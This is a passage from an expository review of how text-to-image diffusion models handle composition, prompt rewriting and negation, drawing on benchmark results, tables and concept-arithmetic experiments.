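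The improvement shows that the denoiser follows a detailed description better than a short one, but not that it can work out the details itself. In *GenOlympiad*, rewriting prompts that require a calculation raised GPT-Image-2.5's score from 6.5 to 55.8 per cent, presumably because the language model did the arithmetic and specified which numbers to put on the dice. On space and 3D prompts, rewriting lowered the strict score from 18.4 to 12.5 per cent, perhaps because perspective is hard to specify in words.

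Rewriting a prompt can also add the test's answers to it. *Lens* (2026) gives the rewriter GenEval's list of required objects, counts, colours and positions, and instructs it to follow that list if the prompt differs. A high score is then hard to attribute to the image model's understanding of the prompt.

Outsiders can't separate the two contributions in closed systems. OpenAI and Google haven't published full descriptions of GPT-Image-2.5 or Nano Banana Pro, and the tables in *Mage-Flow* and *SenseNova-U1.5* leave the sizes of closed models blank. These systems may rewrite prompts internally, and they may not be diffusion models in the sense used here. Their scores measure what each product can do, so they are weak evidence about denoisers.

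### A cup that is not red

Negation is a good test of rules because a single word should reverse what counts as correct. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,800 prompts that vary the number of positive statements ("a red cup") and negated ones ("a non-red cup"). The named objects must appear either way, so a model can't satisfy "a non-red cup" by leaving out the cup. The researchers checked the pictures with programs that detect objects, colours and depth. These programs agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

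These are some of the results, as percentages of correct pictures:

| Model | One positive | One negated | Two positive | Two positive, two negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1 | 44.1 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9 | 47.5 | 29.3 | 3.8 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 76.3 | 42.6 | 50.1 | 6.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2 | 54.8 | 31.0 | 4.7 |

Models that were better at drawing weren't better at negation. Of the eleven models tested, FLUX.2 dev was the best on one positive statement, while Janus-Pro-7B, which isn't a diffusion model, was the best on one negated statement. Elfatairy and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy a negated statement by accident, so Stable Diffusion 1.5's higher score for negation doesn't mean it understands "non-".

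Colour gives the clearest result. Averaged over all models, 85.0 per cent of pictures had the right colour when the prompt asked for it, but only 31.3 per cent avoided a colour that the prompt ruled out. A model that ignored "non-red" in a prompt for a cup would usually pass, because most cups aren't red. The much lower score suggests that the word "red" makes red more likely to appear and that "non-" does little to prevent this. Measuring the effect would require matching prompts without the colour word, which the benchmark doesn't include.

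The table is also relevant to Okawa and colleagues' idea that successes multiply. If FLUX.2 dev handled each statement independently, with a success rate of 76.3 per cent, it would get two right 58 per cent of the time, but it scored 50.1 per cent. The other three models' scores for two statements were also below, or barely equal to, the square of their scores for one. Part of the gap may arise because prompts with two statements about relations name a third object. A model that applied rules perfectly but drew unreliably would also lose accuracy as statements were added, so the steep fall alone isn't evidence against rules.

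*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) included prompts that negate whole objects, such as "There is not an ambulance on the road". People judged the pictures from 300 pairs of prompts on each of two open models, FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image-2512. They still saw the unwanted thing in 87.3 per cent of the pictures from negated prompts. The models almost never did the exact opposite of what the prompts required, since the thing appeared only in the picture from the negated prompt in just 3 of the 600 pairs.

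The open models responded most to words with a negative meaning, such as "absent" or "dirty", less to prefixes, as in "unlit", and least to "no" and "not". A model that applied a rule for negation would treat "the tiger is absent" and "there is no tiger" alike. Gautam and colleagues measured the responses with an automatic score whose categories agreed poorly with people's, so the order is more reliable than the sizes of the differences. On the same prompts and score, GPT-Image-1.5 had a sensitivity to negation of 0.093, about 3.5 times the open models' average of 0.027 but far below the perfect score of 1.

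### Is the text encoder to blame?

CLIP's matching task rarely requires it to represent word order, because "a dog bites a man" and "a man bites a dog" will hardly ever be in the same batch. The task rarely requires CLIP to represent "no" either, because captions mainly name what a picture shows.

The text encoder is only part of the problem. When Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to handle negation, overall accuracy rose only from 14.5 to 14.9 per cent, though the two runs also used different guidance scales. The denoiser had learned from the old encoder's vectors, so it may not have been able to use the new distinctions. The models in the experiments with coloured shapes had no text encoder, and they still attached the wrong shape to a size. In FLUX.1, the experiments on features showed that the text stream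 can represent "without", yet the model draws the cat anyway.

### Adding and subtracting concepts

Arithmetic on concepts, sometimes called concept algebra, is a way to combine them without relying on the model's grammar. Suppose that two properties $a$ and $b$, such as "a dog" and "on a beach", are independent once the picture is known. Bayes' rule then gives $p(x\mid a,b)\propto p(x\mid a)\,p(x\mid b)/p(x)$. If this holds at every noise level, the noise prediction for both properties is

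$$\epsilon(a,b)=\epsilon(\varnothing)+\left[\epsilon(a)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\right]+\left[\epsilon(b)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\right]$$

where $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ is the prediction for the empty prompt. Subtracting a bracket instead of adding it steers the picture away from that property. The "negative prompt" field in many image programs works in much the same way. It can keep a lamp off a desk, but the user has already done the work of interpreting "no lamp".

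This arithmetic applies the same operation to any concepts, as a rule would. But the sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so adding the vectors for "dog", "bites" and "man" can't specify who bites whom. Likewise, adding the vectors for "red", "brown", "dog" and "collar" can't specify whether the dog or the collar is red.

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) combined concepts in the text vectors of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They wrote 1,500 prompts from a fixed list of concepts, such as hair colours, poses and places, and gave each concept its own block of ten adjustable numbers. They trained a linear map to rebuild each prompt's text vectors, about 1.3 million numbers, from the blocks of the concepts in that prompt. To change dark hair to blonde, they emptied the dark-hair block and filled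 in the blonde-hair block.

The training prompts left out certain combinations, such as blonde hair with blue eyes in particular scenes, but edits still produced them. El Harzli and colleagues inspected more than 50 pictures, and the hair colour had changed correctly in all of them. They note that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes altered other things too.

The combinations were new to the linear map, but Stable Diffusion's training images surely included blonde people with blue eyes. So the experiment shows that these concepts occupy separable parts of the text vectors, but not whether the denoiser can draw combinations absent from its training data. Each block also represents a fixed pair, such as "blonde hair". The scheme would not determine whose hair is blonde in a picture of two people.

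### What a wrong picture shows

Suppose a model receives the prompt "a man bites a dog" and draws a dog biting a man. The text encoder may have given the prompt nearly the same vectors as "a dog bites a man". The denoiser may have received a clear difference and failed to use it. Or it may have represented the right scene at some point and then drawn the more familiar one. The picture shows that the whole system, from prompt to picture, didn't apply the rule that the subject does the biting in this case, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

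A correct picture is also ambiguous, because the model may have seen many like it. The pattern of errors across many prompts is more informative. A rule applies whatever the concepts are, so a system that followed rules but drew unreliably should fail about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar combinations that are equally hard to draw. In these experiments, the models' errors depended on their training data. The models learned combinations further from the training examples later, gave triangles the colour that the captions had left out, and associated "small" with the only shape that had been small in training. Okawa and colleagues also show that Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced lizards in new colours, but changed the background or the lighting when the prompt asked for a coloured panda.

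"Structure without symbolic rules" is a fair description of this evidence if "structure" means that the model reuses parts. A small model with suitable training data can recombine shape, size and colour almost perfectly, so recombination doesn't require built-in symbols. In large models, success depends on the parts and on how the prompt combines them. These models nearly always manage to draw a named object or give it a common colour. They often assign two colours to two objects correctly, but rarely exclude something when the prompt says "no". Generated faces are similarly uneven, with eyes reliably in place but earlobes that don't match.

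None of this rules out a mechanism inside the model that works like a rule in a limited area, or a tensor-like binding whose vectors overlap too much. The benchmark averages can't settle the question either, because they don't show whether a model that succeeds with one word order also succeeds with the reverse. Testing that would take pairs of prompts such as "a dog bites a man" and "a man bites a dog", each drawn from many seeds, with the animals and people equally easy to see. If the model failed much more often on the second prompt, researchers could add a vector for the missing relation inside the model, as Park and colleagues did for colour, to help show whether the denoiser can draw the scene at all.
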